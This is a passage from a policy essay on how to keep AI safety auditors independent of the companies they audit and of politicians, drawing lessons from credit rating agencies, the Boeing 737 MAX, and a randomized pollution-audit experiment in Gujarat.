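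- someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months may not work on it;
- nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining the company they audited for a year after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could accept a job there the day after finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

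The auditor must also describe what it could not examine. This is one of the law's better features, because a clean report on a narrow question can easily mislead. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that registering auditors under an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is as much as the federal government gives CAISI to test models.

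The two laws will have little direct effect on frontier developers at first, because SB 53 requires no audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step toward a system that requires more audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

### When the company chooses its auditor

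The White House Accord leaves more undefined than California does. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was reviewing, or agree on a scope that left out the main dangers. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also argues for rules for auditors, so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones.

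Both critics have a commercial interest in strict auditor qualifications, which would bring firms like theirs business and keep cheaper rivals out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and the second commentary carries the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN. Their point is still correct, because a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

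Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and could take their business elsewhere. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that had received that rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the banks and the pursuit of market share, but also flawed computer models and a lack of staff.

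Even an independent rating agency, with no financial interest in the outcome, would have made many of the same errors if it had used the same models. AI auditors have few tested methods, so they too could be honest but wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates safety checks to the company it regulates. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, and said that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that some of the employees acting for the FAA had known of problems but not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived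 undue pressure.

Staffing also mattered, since about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. A panel of international regulators found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, partly because it received the information in fragments. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound but needed improvement. Congress kept the system in 2020 and gave the FAA more control over which employees could take part.

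An outside AI auditor would be more independent than a Boeing employee. The Boeing case more closely resembles the Accord's internal teams, or a small federal office that licensed auditors and relied on whatever they reported.

### Making auditors more independent

One remedy is to stop companies from choosing or paying their auditors. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own pollution auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent did. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that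 a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment combined several changes, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure again than AI safety. But an inspector could repeat some AI audit work, such as trying to get past a model's filters, and the rest of the system would be simple to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If companies spent $100 billion a year on computing, a 0.1 percent charge would raise the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISI.

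Having the government assign evaluators has met resistance in other fields. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to some securities, and the SEC never adopted one. Assigning AI auditors by lottery would also be of limited use while only a handful of groups could do the audits.

Auditors could also be liable for false reports. Standard & Poor's, another rating agency, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims about its ratings before the crisis, so penalties can be large, though they can take years. But liability can drive auditors away. When Congress exposed rating agencies to more lawsuits in 2010, they refused to let issuers quote their ratings in official documents for new securities. Sales of some securities stalled, and the SEC quickly waived its requirement to include the ratings. A small AI testing group also could never pay for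 the damage from a catastrophe. Punishing auditors for lying or skipping promised work would make more sense than punishing them for honest judgments that proved wrong.

The last remedy is a board that audits the auditors. Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, proposed one in 2021 that would certify AI auditors and set their standards, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. Financial auditing has had such a board since 2002. Some of its employees changed sides and joined the accounting firm KPMG, which obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Even so, the board exposes poor audits that would otherwise go unnoticed. Its inspectors found in 2023 that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits examined, although the inspectors deliberately pick risky ones.

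### Officials who abuse the power

The opposite fear is that officials would be too independent of the companies and too easily controlled by politicians. A president could use a safety law to punish a company that had criticized him, or to make chatbots say what he liked. The June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly an administration can withdraw a product without published criteria. The concern about speech is also realistic, because in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A company that depends on government sales has a reason to adjust its model for all its users.

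Supervisors can pressure companies without issuing an order. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue Maria Vullo, a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The association claimed that she had used her power over insurers to make them stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The justices did not decide whether the claim was true, and an appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages. New York has put its new AI office in the same department.

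Supporters of federal controls propose four main safeguards, most of which appear in the FRONTIER Act's provisions on emergency orders.

If the grounds for an order are limited to catastrophic dangers, an official could not use a chatbot's political opinions to justify one. This works only if someone can check the facts, because an official acting in bad faith would claim to have found a weapons risk. Courts can check them, but their review may come too late for a company whose model is already losing value. Time limits on orders reduce the damage in the meantime. Reports to Congress let the president's opponents scrutinize an order, but they do little if his own party controls both chambers and has no interest in doing so.

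None of the four stops an official from doing favors. An administration could quietly ignore a friendly company's bad test result, and there would be no order for a court to review. The better protection is to publish test results on a fixed schedule, with only dangerous details removed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence, and such a law could also require publication.

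Preventing industry capture and preventing political abuse sometimes require opposite measures. If officials choose the auditors instead of companies, auditors depend less on the companies, but an official can send the harshest auditor to a company he dislikes. Drawing the auditor by lot from a list of licensed auditors, as in Gujarat, would prevent either side from choosing. Officials would still have some influence over who gets onto the list, so anyone refused should receive written reasons and have a right of appeal.
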